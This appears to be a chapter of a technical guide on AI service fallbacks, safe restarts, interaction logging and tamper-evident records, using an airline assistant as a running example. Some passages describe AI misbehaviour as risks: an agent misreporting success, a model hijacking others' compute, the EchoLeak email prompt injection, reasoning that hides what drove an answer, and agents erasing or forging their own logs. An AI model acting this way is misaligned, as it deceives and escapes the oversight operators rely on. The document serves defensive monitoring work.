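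Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft was not yet training models on the code and intended to revise it after a public consultation, for use from 2027. Even a model trained on the code might follow the rule only most of the time. Operators will still need access controls that the agent cannot change, and they should give the agent an approved way to report failure.

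An operator can measure how an agent behaves in a reduced mode by giving it tasks that the mode makes impossible. For example, the airline could give the assistant 200 rebooking tasks without the booking tool and count how many end with a plain report that it could not rebook the traveller. Any other result means the assistant either found another way to rebook or falsely reported success.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

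Control engineers have a more rigorous way to choose a fallback. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple one serves as backup, and a switch chooses between them. Engineers verify only the simple controller and the switch, so the complex controller can be one that nobody fully understands. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used control laws from the older 747.

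The switch relies on a recoverable set, *R*. This contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the machine inside both *R* and its safety limits, whatever disturbances the engineers have allowed for. The switch works as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The switch calculates every state that the command could lead to before the next check.
3. If all those states are in *R*, the command goes ahead.
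4. If any of them is outside *R*, the simple controller takes over.

The machine is still in *R* when the simple controller takes over, so the simple controller can keep it safe. A machine that starts in *R* therefore stays within its safety limits however badly the complex controller behaves.

A drone flying towards a wall at its top speed of *v* = 10 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by *a* = 5 metres a second every second, needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 10 metres to stop. If the switch and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the drone travels another three metres before it starts to slow, so the switch must be triggered while the wall is at least 13 metres away.

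Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International published a standard practice for it, F3269, for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft systems in 2021. The standard describes a system with a complex function, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, such as circling or landing.

Parts of an AI system can meet this standard. Suppose every refund passes through a small program that keeps a running total and rejects any refund that would take the day's total above $50,000. Engineers can prove that the program never approves more than $50,000 in a day, whatever the model does. The only state is the running total, and the recovery action is to reject the refund.

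No comparable guarantee exists for what a language model writes, because nobody can specify the complete set of safe answers or calculate whether the next sentence will fall outside it. The classifier that switches Fable's requests to a weaker model can miss harmful ones. Anthropic justifies the fallback on the grounds that the weaker model is less capable and so can give less help, which is a reasonable defence against misuse. However, Anthropic found in tests after the Amazon report that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had, so sending those requests to Opus 4.8 may do little to limit the help a user gets.

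A weaker model is a poor fallback when the problem is wrong answers, because it will probably make more mistakes. The airline would do better with ordinary software, such as a page of current fare rules, a booking form or a fixed message with a telephone number. Engineers can test these thoroughly, although someone still has to keep the fare rules up to date.

### Fallbacks that did harm

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigator, the autopilot disconnected when the speed readings became inconsistent. The flight controls also changed from "normal law", in which software protects the aircraft from stalling, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled.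 Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The reduced mode gave the pilots a harder job with less protection, and they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning added to the confusion because the software treated the sensor data as invalid at very low measured speeds and silenced the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again.

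An airline faces a milder version of the same problem when its assistant stops and its staff have not rebooked a passenger by hand for a year. Staff need regular practice in the reduced mode, and their screens should show which protections that mode has removed.

Cruise's robotaxis had a fallback, pulling over out of traffic, that was safe in most situations but dangerous after hitting a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent investigated for Cruise and reported in January 2024 that the car had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. It then tried to pull over, as programmed, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this behaviour.

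The car should have stayed where it was. Pulling over usually protects passengers and other drivers, but here the decision relied on the same faulty assessment of the collision that had made a fallback necessary. When a system cannot identify what has gone wrong, its fallback should be safe under every likely explanation.

A fallback that works for one machine can also fail when a whole fleet uses it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said afterwards that its robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service. It said it had introduced the confirmations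 as a precaution early in its deployment and would adapt them to its current scale.

Many AI services use people as their fallback in the same way. Suppose the airline's staff can handle 15 travellers a minute and usually get ten. If a fault in the assistant sends the staff 40 a minute, 1,500 travellers will be waiting after an hour, and the last to join will wait 100 minutes. The operator should therefore test the reduced mode with everyone in it at once. It should also tell travellers with less urgent requests to come back later.

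An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a stopped car may block an ambulance, but an assistant that only answers questions can usually stop safely between sentences. An agent part-way through a transaction is more like these vehicles, because stopping it leaves the transaction unfinished.

### Stopping an agent part-way

Suppose an agent moves a traveller to another flight by cancelling the old seat, paying the fee and booking the new seat. If a trigger stops it after the cancellation, the traveller has no seat at all. A different order makes every stopping point tolerable:

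| Last step completed | What the traveller has | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the new seat for 30 minutes | Old seat | Nothing, since the hold expires |
| Pay the fee | Old seat and a charge | Refund the fee, or finish the change |
| Confirm the new seat | Both seats | Cancel the old seat |
| Cancel the old seat | New seat | Send the confirmation |

Database engineers call a step that reverses an earlier one, such as the refund, a compensating action. No compensating action can unsend an email or take back a file that someone has copied, so an agent should leave steps like these until last or wait for approval. A conventional program should carry out the compensating actions, since the operator may have stopped the agent because its judgement had become unreliable.

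The operator also has to choose between stopping the agent at once and letting it finish its current transaction. Finishing makes sense if the alarm concerns slow service or rising costs. If the agent is cancelling the wrong bookings, it should stop immediately, and staff can repair the few transactions it leaves unfinished.

A stop can interrupt a tool call before the reply arrives, so nobody knows whether the booking system took the payment. Repeating the call could charge the traveller twice. Engineers avoid this by attaching a unique number to each payment. If the same number arrives again, the booking system returns the earlier result instead of charging again.

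To resume a long task, an agent needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. An agent that saves one every ten minutes loses five minutes of work on average when it stops. Software should check the facts again before the agent continues, because they may have changed since the checkpoint. For example, a seat that was available may have been sold. If a planted instruction misled the agent, every checkpoint saved after the agent read the instruction contains it. The operator then has to restart from an earlier checkpoint and keep out the document that contained it.

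### When the fallback has the same fault

Switching to another model achieves little if both models read the same outdated fare rules. The two models may also share a router, a system prompt, a filter or much of their training data.

Suppose the main model gets 2% of requests wrong and the fallback gets 5% wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.1% of requests. If the fallback gets half of the main model's failed requests wrong, both are wrong on 1%, ten times as many. The operator can estimate this overlap before an incident by testing the fallback on a sample of requests that the main model got wrong.

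O'Brien and colleagues imagine a more serious version, in which a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a list of essential customers, but about 15% of those customers' answers are still wrong, so the security team shuts the model down completely. The developer then refuses to restore any earlier model until it has tested that model for the same behavior. This precaution is sound because a newly discovered fault may have been present for several versions.

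Capacity is another shared weakness. If a fallback model normally handles 5% of traffic and a fault sends it everything, its load rises twentyfold. The operator needs spare servers or a rule about whose requests to drop.

### Before full service resumes

A repair needs its own tests because it may not remove the fault or may introduce a new one. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing before a developer restores a model, ideally with outside auditors, and extremely strict standards for restoring any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. They also suggest exempting such cases from contractual uptime guarantees, which could otherwise lead a developer to restore a dangerous model early.

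Before Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extremely strong. Whoever approves a restart also needs to see every related alarm, as OpenAI's July restart of its hacking evaluations showed.

Operators can restore service in stages, for example to 1%, 10% and then all of the traffic. The length of each stage should depend on how rare the fault was. If it affected a share *f* of requests, about 3/*f* requests without a recurrence are enough to show with 95% confidence that it has become less common. That means 375 requests for a fault that affected 0.8% of them, and 300,000 for one that affected 1 in 100,000. A service with ten million requests a day would need three days at 1% of traffic to reach 300,000. The calculation assumes that monitoring would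 detect every recurrence.

A week without incidents while the booking tool is off does not count towards these totals. The airline could instead test the repaired assistant by replaying recent requests on a copy of the booking system, then turn the real tool back on for a few travellers, with a strict limit on cancellations.

Restarting also releases the work that has piled up. If a service that can handle 1,200 tasks a minute receives 1,000 a minute and stops for two hours, 120,000 tasks will be waiting. It can clear only 200 of them a minute while keeping up with new ones, so catching up takes ten hours. Many of the waiting tasks will no longer make sense, such as a request to change a flight that has already left. Software should discard those and ask users to confirm the rest before an agent acts on them.

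## What to record about each interaction

Before anyone can approve a restart, investigators have to explain what went wrong, which depends on what the system had already recorded. Suppose a traveller asks the airline's assistant to move a flight to Friday and later finds the whole booking cancelled. Investigators will want to know what input the system received, what it did, which version was running, who authorised the cancellation and what results the safeguards returned. The interaction record needs specific fields to answer each of these questions.

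### From questions to fields

Investigators need the model's exact input: the system prompt, conversation, retrieved passages and tool results, in the order the software assembled them. A copy of the conversation may differ from that input. During the Claude Code fault that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, for example, a saved session could contain reasoning that the model no longer received. The record should also include the text of retrieved passages. If it holds only the name of the fare-rules page, and someone has since corrected the page, investigators will find the right fee there and may wrongly blame the model.

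The system's action has three parts: what the model asked for, what the tool received and what the booking system changed. For example, the model may have asked to change a flight, and the tool's code turned that into a cancellation and a new booking that failed. An operator who stores only the model's request cannot tell this from a case where the model asked to cancel.

Providers may update a model without renaming it, so a model's name is not enough to show which version ran. Operators can give every prompt, filter, tool and document a version number or a hash, a short code that is computed from a text and changes whenever the text does. They should also record which server handled each request. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests for one model, and a label for the server type would separate those requests from the rest. A company that reaches a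 model through an API cannot see the hardware, but it can store the provider's identifier for each response, which may let the provider look up the server.

To tell whether an action was authorised, investigators need the user's account, the permissions in force and the credentials the agent used. If a person approved the action, investigators also need the text on the confirmation screen. For example, a traveller might press "yes" on a screen offering to change a flight, and the agent might then cancel it. A record of the "yes" alone would not show what the traveller had agreed to.

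Filters should record their scores and thresholds even when they let a request through. If the request is later linked to a fault, a score of 0.49 against a threshold of 0.50 suggests that the threshold is too high, while a score of 0.02 suggests that the filter does not detect that kind of fault at all. The record should also show whether a filter passed the request or never ran.

### One step in full

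Here is what an operator might store for the step in which the assistant cancelled the booking. The values are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Task 4821, step 7, started by step 1; session and customer codes |
| Time | 14:03:07.412 to 14:03:08.020 UTC, clock accurate to 5 milliseconds |
| Model | Name requested, exact version that answered, provider's response identifier |
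| Instructions | System prompt version 212, tool descriptions version 40, with hashes |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, random seed, limit of 2,000 tokens, reason for stopping |
| Routing and hardware | Region, server group, chip type, version of the serving software |
| Input | Every piece of text in order, including the fare rules as retrieved |
| Output | Text, any available reasoning and the proposed tool call |
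| Tool call | Tool and version, arguments, credentials, unique request number |
| Tool result | Full reply or error message, and the booking before and after |
| Filters | Version, score, threshold and decision of each |
| Approval | Who approved, what the screen showed, the answer and its time |
| Reduced mode | Cancellations limited to five a minute since 13:55, and the trigger responsible |

Software should write the first part of this record before it calls the tool. If the machine fails during the call, investigators will still know that the assistant attempted a cancellation, and they can use the request number to check the booking system to see whether it went through.

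Clock accuracy matters because the assistant, filters and booking system run on different machines, each with its own clock. If each clock can be wrong by up to *e*, investigators can be sure which of two events came first only when the recorded times differ by more than 2*e*. If the clocks are accurate to one second, a cancellation and an approval recorded 1.5 seconds apart could have happened in either order, but clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds would show which came first.

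### Linking the steps

A trace joins the records of all the steps in one task. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for software measurements. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* calls each unit of work a span. Every span has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of the trace. Every span except the first, called the root, also has the identifier of its parent, the span that started it.

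For the Friday flight, the root span covers the whole agent run. Under it are spans for a model call, a search of the fare rules, a second model call, the call to the booking system and a final model call that writes the reply. Software passes the trace identifier with each request, so every machine can label its span and a program can later assemble the tree. The parent identifiers also show which step started which, even if the machines' clocks differ.

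A task can lead to work that starts much later. If the assistant queues a refund and another agent processes it the next day, that agent's run gets its own trace. OpenTelemetry lets software attach a link from one trace to the other. Without the link, investigators would have to match the traces by booking number or by guesswork.

A span also has a status, and the default value, "Unset", means the operation finished without an error. The wrong cancellation would have that status, because the booking system correctly carried out the request it received from the assistant's software.

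### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

If suppliers name their fields differently, an operator has to translate the names before comparing records. OpenTelemetry is therefore developing shared names for model calls, searches, tool calls and agent runs. Its *Inside the LLM Call* shows how the coding assistant in Microsoft's editor VS Code produces a trace that uses these names, and says OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code can also export data in OpenTelemetry's formats.

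By default, software that follows the conventions leaves out prompts, answers, tool arguments and tool results, because they are often large and may contain personal information. For the lost booking, a default trace could show that a named model read 3,100 tokens, wrote 180 and called a cancellation tool, but not which booking the assistant cancelled or what the traveller had asked for.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives operators three choices: record no content, put the content in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. It recommends the third for live services with a lot of data or sensitive data, because the operator can then give engineers access to timings but not conversations. An operator who wants to investigate incidents should choose one of the last two before the first incident.

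Even after an operator turns on content recording, the record can have gaps. For retrieved documents, the conventions ask for at least an identifier and a relevance score, which would not show that the fare rules have changed since the retrieval. The field for a tool's result covers only successful calls, so the operator should make sure the record also includes error messages from failed calls, which the model reads too.

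OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the model a customer requested and the one that generated the response. A difference between them would show a switch such as the one from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, if the provider reports it. There are also fields for the agent's version, the temperature, the seed and the reason the model stopped. The April 2026 version had no fields for human approvals, chip type or reduced modes, so operators have to add their own.

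The conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), which makes a database for this kind of data, version 1.37 replaced the field that named the AI system with one that names the provider, and version 1.40 added a span for searches. Anyone searching a year of records may need both the old and the new names. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August the repository had no official release and still marked them as "Development". Using the shared names still makes sense, as does storing the conventions' version in every record.

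### What investigators of agent incidents need

OpenTelemetry's fields come mainly from the needs of engineers who are fixing slow or broken software. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start instead from the possible causes of harm. They adapt methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error, in which an accident has a chain of causes reaching from an organisation's decisions to one person's mistake. For agents, they propose three classes of cause:

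| Class | What it covers | Possible cause of the lost booking |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | The prompt tells the assistant to cancel before it rebooks |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | The booking system times out after the cancellation |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, execution | The assistant treats "move" as "cancel" |

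Scaffolding is the code around the model that assembles its input and passes its requests to tools. A "cognitive error" is a visible flaw in an agent's behaviour, and the term does not imply a human-like mind. An incident can have causes from all three classes, and different people can fix them. The airline can rewrite the prompt, for example, while the supplier of the booking system deals with the time-out.

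Ezell and colleagues then list the information that would help investigators choose between these explanations. Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first. System documentation should include a log of changes to the training, scaffolding and other components. Information about tools should include each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. It should also show how the agent got access, because it may use the customer's password, the developer's credentials or an account it created itself.

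Some information belongs in an incident report, and the operator should keep the rest for investigators who ask. The report can contain the exact versions, basic settings, a description of the tools and a redacted log. Complete logs and the scaffolding code are more sensitive, so investigators might examine them under controlled access.

The paper applies this scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first explanation would suggest marking outside text more clearly, and the second would suggest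 changing how the model responds to it. They say investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences.

The paper analyses only one case, EchoLeak, and uses only public information to do so. The case clearly shows which questions investigators can't answer without the logs, but it provides less evidence about how often they would find the cause with them.

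### Whether to store written reasoning

The two explanations of EchoLeak are hard to tell apart without the model's written reasoning, and so are those of the lost booking. If the assistant wrote "the customer wants to cancel", investigators should look at how it interpreted the request. If it wrote "I'll cancel first and then rebook", they should look at the order of the steps and why the second one failed.

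The model's reasoning is some evidence of how it reached its answer, because the model reads its earlier tokens as it generates later ones. But the reasoning may omit what decided the answer. In a 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to questions and examined cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Those models are now old and the hints were artificial, so the figures are weak evidence about a current agent's reasoning on a long task. They do show that investigators cannot rule out a cause because the reasoning never mentions it.

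Operators should store the model's reasoning when they can get it, and label it as model output. Investigators can then check it against the rest of the record. For example, if the assistant wrote that the fare rules required a cancellation, the retrieved passage will show whether they did. If the provider returns only a summary or no reasoning, the operator should record that fact so that nobody later mistakes a summary for the full text.

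Developers who run their own models could in principle store the internal activity as well, but the amount of data is enormous. A model with 100 layers that computes 16,000 numbers in each layer for every token, at two bytes a number, produces 3.2 megabytes (MB) per token, or 32 gigabytes (GB) for a request of 10,000 tokens. The text of that request takes up about 40 kilobytes (kB). Keeping the exact tokens and the model's weights takes far less storage, and the developer can use them to recompute much of the activity later.

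### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Aircraft carry one recorder for measurements and another for sound. Investigators use the two together, much as they use an AI system's tool logs and written reasoning. The measurements show what the aircraft did, and the pilots' words may help explain why. Road vehicles have recorders with narrower purposes.

| Recorder | What it stores | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
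| Flight data recorder | At least 88 measurements, such as altitude, airspeed and control positions | Last 25 hours |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Pilots' conversations and cockpit sounds | Last 2 hours, or 25 on affected new US aircraft |
| Event data recorder in a US car | 15 basic items, such as speed, braking and seat-belt use | Seconds around a crash |
| Automated-driving record under UN Regulation 157 | Dated events, such as activation and requests for the driver to take over | Until newer events overwrite them |

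PlaneFYI's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)* gives the figure of 88 measurements and also describes the recorder's crash-protected memory. Under the industry standard ED-112A, that memory must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. An AI operator can get similar protection more easily by sending each record immediately to a separate system, so that the records survive if the AI system fails.

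An older rule from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, also sets the range, accuracy, resolution and sampling interval for each measurement. It requires the recorder to run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, so crews cannot record only the flights that seem interesting.

Cockpit voice recorders that kept two hours of sound often kept too little. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the voice recorder overwrote the sound of the event before anyone secured the recording. The FAA (2026) has since raised the requirement to 25 hours for affected new aircraft. Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026) reports that the rule covers commercial aircraft built on or after 16 May 2025 that can carry 30 or more passengers.

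A car's event data recorder keeps overwriting a few seconds of measurements and saves them when it detects a crash, for instance because an airbag inflates. US rules originally set the period before the crash at five seconds, with two samples a second, and a 2024 rule raises this to 20 seconds, with ten samples a second. This design needs very little memory, but it depends on a crash being easy to detect, and an AI service has no comparable signal when an assistant quotes the wrong fee.

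UN Regulation 157 covers cars that steer and brake automatically on certain roads while the driver remains available to take over. The car must record when the system starts and stops, when it prompts the driver to take over and why, when it begins an emergency manoeuvre and when it detects a collision. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to one second and a number identifying the software version. These entries help establish whether the person or the system was driving, which often matters for liability. They do not include camera images. After a failure like the Cruise car's, these entries could show a collision and the start of a manoeuvre, but not that the software had misclassified the collision.

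An AI operator can copy this part of the regulation almost directly. A short list of events, each with a time and a software version, can show when an agent started, who approved its actions, when a trigger put it in a reduced mode and who lifted the restriction. The list would take very little space, so the operator could keep it for every run.

### Why a fixed list is not enough for an agent

Even for aircraft, engineers needed decades to find the right measurements to record. According to PlaneFYI, the first US requirement, in 1958, covered five: altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and time. The FAA rules of 1987 required 6, 11 or 17, depending on the aircraft's age or design. When Boeing 737s crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991 and Pittsburgh in 1994, their recorders stored 5 and 13 measurements respectively, and neither stored the rudder's position. US investigators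 eventually attributed both crashes to the rudder moving the wrong way, but took more than four years to reach that conclusion about the second. In 1997 the FAA expanded the list to 88 measurements for new aircraft.

The list could eventually become good enough because an aircraft has a limited number of controls, surfaces and engines, and the laws of motion connect them. Investigators can estimate a missing measurement from the others, as they did with the rudder. But an agent's behaviour can depend on any sentence in any document it reads, and if the operator failed to store that sentence, investigators could not work it out from the rest of the record. An agent's tools also change, so a list that was complete in March may lack the most important field in April, after the airline gives its assistant access to hotel bookings.

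A flight recorder also stores very little data. At 1,024 12-bit numbers a second, a common rate on modern airliners, 25 hours of data take up about 138 MB. A service that handles ten million requests a day at 40 kB each produces that much in 30 seconds.

The computer scientists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a broader recorder for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal state, because investigators may otherwise be unable to find out how and why it caused an accident. In 2022 they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots, such as those that talk to people in care homes.

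Their proposal fits a robot whose software chooses from a known set of actions and can store the reason for each choice. A language model's "relevant internal state" is the enormous set of numbers described above, and no short list of them explains an answer. But recording inputs and decisions as well as movements makes sense for both. For an agent, that means recording fixed fields such as versions, permissions, approvals and modes, and the complete text of everything the model read and wrote.

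### How much space the records need

Complete text sounds expensive to store, but often it isn't. At 40 kB a request, or roughly 10,000 tokens of English, ten million requests take up

10,000,000 × 40 kB = 400 GB a day

and 180 days of them take up 72 terabytes (TB). At two cents per gigabyte per month, that much storage costs about $1,440 a month. If each request costs one cent to serve, the service itself costs $100,000 a day. Monitoring products that make every word searchable cost much more, which is another reason to put the text in ordinary storage and keep only references in the trace.

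Agents can make the total far larger, because each model call usually includes everything that came before it. Suppose a task has 50 steps and each adds 8 kB of text. Storing the complete input at every step takes 8 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 10,200 kB, or about 10 MB. Storing each new piece once takes 400 kB. For a million such tasks a day, storing complete inputs takes 10.2 TB, while storing only the new pieces takes 0.4 TB.

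The operator can save this space by storing each piece of text once and recording, for every model call, an ordered list of the pieces in its input. The software must make that list after shortening or deleting any text. Otherwise the record will show the input that engineers intended, and a fault like the one in Claude Code will remain hidden.

Screenshots are harder to compress in this way. An agent that browses the web and saves a 500 kB image at each of its 50 steps produces 25 MB per task, or 25 TB a day for a million daily tasks. An operator might keep images only for steps that submit a form or make a payment, and store the page's text for the others.

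### Which requests to record

Operators who cannot or do not want to keep everything have to choose what to keep. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* says that a random 1% of traces, or less, often represents a busy service very accurately. This is true for measuring quality. If a service handles ten million requests and 2% of its answers are bad, a 1% sample contains 100,000 requests and gives the rate of bad answers to within about 0.1 percentage points.

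The same 1% sample is nearly useless for investigating a particular complaint, because there is a 99% chance that the operator discarded the relevant request. Rare faults are almost as hard to study. If a fault occurs about 100 times a day, the sample will contain no example of it on about 37% of days.

Operators need to sample whole tasks when they monitor agents. If software kept each step independently with a probability of 10%, it would almost never keep every step of a 50-step task. Operators usually base the decision on the trace identifier, so that every machine makes the same choice about a task. OpenTelemetry calls this head sampling when the decision is made near the start. Head sampling can use the information available at that point, so an operator can keep every run of a newly released model, but it can't select the runs that later go wrong.

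Tail sampling waits until most or all of the trace is complete, so the operator can keep every task that contained an error, took unusually long or set off a filter. OpenTelemetry warns that this can require dozens or even hundreds of machines, because software has to hold all the spans until the trace is kept or discarded. The software may also have to fall back on simpler sampling when too much data arrives, which could well happen during an incident. If agents run for three hours, it has to hold three hours of data. Tail sampling also keeps only what its rules select, so it would probably miss a confident but wrong answer about a fee that involved no error or delay.

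Any rule that keeps only some records also distorts the statistics. Suppose monitors flag 1% of ten million requests and 30% of those are bad, while 1% of the remaining requests are bad. The operator keeps all 100,000 flagged requests and a random 1% of the rest, which is 99,000. Of the stored requests, 15.6% are bad, but the true rate is 1.29%. To recover the true rate, the operator has to count each randomly sampled record 100 times, so every record needs a field for the probability that the software would keep it.

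The operator can also record more after an alarm. For example, it could store the 20 most likely alternatives for each token the model generates, which can help engineers diagnose a sampling fault. At eight bytes each, the alternatives add 80 kB to the record of a 500-token answer, tripling a 40 kB record. This makes sense only for the affected servers, and only until engineers have found the fault. However, recording that starts after the alarm can capture only later occurrences, and an incident such as an agent deleting a customer's files may not happen again.

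One remedy, based on the car's event data recorder, is to keep the full text of everything for a limited period and copy out the relevant part when an alarm sounds. The period has to be longer than it usually takes to notice a fault. Anthropic began investigating its routing fault about three weeks after the fault started, so a seven-day store would already have lost roughly the first two weeks of records. A 30-day store for the service in this example needs 12 TB.

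| Policy | Stored each day | Chance that a given request is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 400 GB | 100% |
| Random 1% | 4 GB | 1% |
| Every flagged request and 1% of the rest | 8 GB | 100% if flagged, otherwise 1% |
| Everything for 30 days, then flagged requests only | 400 GB at first, 4 GB after 30 days | 100% for 30 days, then only if flagged |

Ten million requests a day is about 116 a second, well below the 1,000 traces a second that OpenTelemetry lists among its reasons to consider sampling. At that scale, storage costs are a weak reason to discard text. Privacy is a stronger reason because a complete record contains everything travellers told the assistant.

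Complete recording is most justified when an agent can spend money, delete data or contact other people, because a single run may do serious harm and investigators will need the record of that run. For an assistant that only answers questions, the operator could keep the full text for a few weeks, and after that keep only a random sample and every request connected with a complaint or an alarm. In both cases, the operator should record the short list of versions, approvals and modes for every request, which adds 20 GB a day at 2 kB per request.

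## Keeping the records intact, private and long enough

The record of the cancelled booking is useful to investigators only if it still exists when they need it and nobody has altered it. The same record may contain the traveller's passport number and the illness that forced the change of plan, which is a good reason to delete it early. An operator has to settle this conflict before an incident occurs. Some laws set minimum retention periods, and a court can order a company to stop deleting records.

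### Showing that nobody has changed a record

Anyone who administers a log can usually edit it. Suppose an airline employee wants to hide a mistaken refund of $900 by changing the record to $90. A hash chain makes the edit detectable. Software computes the hash for each record *r* from the record itself and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

A simplified example starts with a hash of zero and calculates each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the refund and keeping the last three digits.

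| Record | Refund | Hash | Refund after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 040 | $40 | 040 |
| 2 | $900 | 180 | $90 | 370 |
| 3 | $25 | 285 | $25 | 615 |

The edit changes the hashes of records 2 and 3, although record 3 itself is unchanged. Anyone who knows that the chain should end in 285 can tell that an earlier record has changed. The toy rule is easy to cheat, since a refund of $1,900 would give record 2 the same hash as $900. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce much longer hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

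To confirm that one record belongs to a chain of ten million, an auditor has to recompute every hash after it. A Merkle tree requires far fewer steps. In an example from transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, software hashes each of four records, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair hashes to get a top hash. To check record 2, an auditor needs only the hash of record 1 and the joint hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor hashes record 2, combines the result with those two hashes in turn, and compares the final result with the top hash. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the check, so ten million records need 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

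Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a tree of this kind that grows as events arrive. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed 3 kB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, where a chain might need 800 MB. It handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, enough for a service with ten million requests a day to record about 15 events per request. An operator who deletes old events can also use the tree to prove that an agreed rule allowed each deletion, which is useful for records with an expiry date.

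### Lodging the newest hash elsewhere

A chain or tree gives little protection if the operator holds the only copy. The employee who changes the $900 refund can also recompute every later hash, and the new chain will be consistent. The edit will be discovered only if someone outside the airline knows that the old chain ended in 285.

The airline could therefore send its newest hash to an auditor or a large customer every hour. In 1995 the company Surety began publishing a hash each week in the *New York Times*, so to rewrite its log it would have had to alter printed newspapers in libraries. The interval matters because an operator who sends a hash at midnight can still rewrite that day's records at 11 p.m.

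Someone also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach treat the log's operator as untrusted and rely on auditors, who repeatedly demand proof that old events are still present and that the current log only adds to earlier versions. The auditors need to compare what they were shown, since a dishonest operator could show them different versions of the log. A failed check reveals that something changed but can't restore the original record, so the operator also needs to keep a second copy elsewhere.

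### What the hashes cannot prove

A matching hash shows that a record has not changed since the operator lodged the hash, but the record may still have been false from the start. If faulty software logged that the traveller approved a cancellation when no confirmation screen appeared, the hash of that false entry will still match.

Crosby and Wallach acknowledge this limit. They assume that the programs sending events to the log are honest, and their method protects only events that arrived before someone took over the log server. An intruder who takes control at noon can forge records from then on, but cannot alter the morning's records without detection.

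Hashes also don't reveal events that nobody recorded. Operators can find some of these gaps by numbering each program's records and comparing the log with an independent count. If the booking system carried out 5,212 cancellations for the assistant yesterday and the log contains 5,209, three are missing. This comparison fails if both figures come from the same faulty software.

### Keeping agents away from their own records

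An agent that can write to its own records may damage them without intending to deceive. Asked to free disk space, it might delete the largest files it finds, which could well be logs. An outsider might also plant an instruction for it to erase its traces. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, have an incentive to mislead incident investigators, and that scientists lack reliable ways to minimise the problem. Their memo is a policy argument and doesn't measure how often this happens, but restricting access is easy enough to be worthwhile anyway.

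The software that passes the agent's requests to its tools should write the records, through an account the agent cannot access, and send them immediately to a separate machine. That account should be able to add records but not change or delete them. The agent should not be able to add records itself, because it could then insert an approval that nobody gave. If the agent keeps notes on its own work, the operator can store them as model output. Letting the agent read the records is also risky, since an agent that sees filter scores could learn which wording passes the filter.

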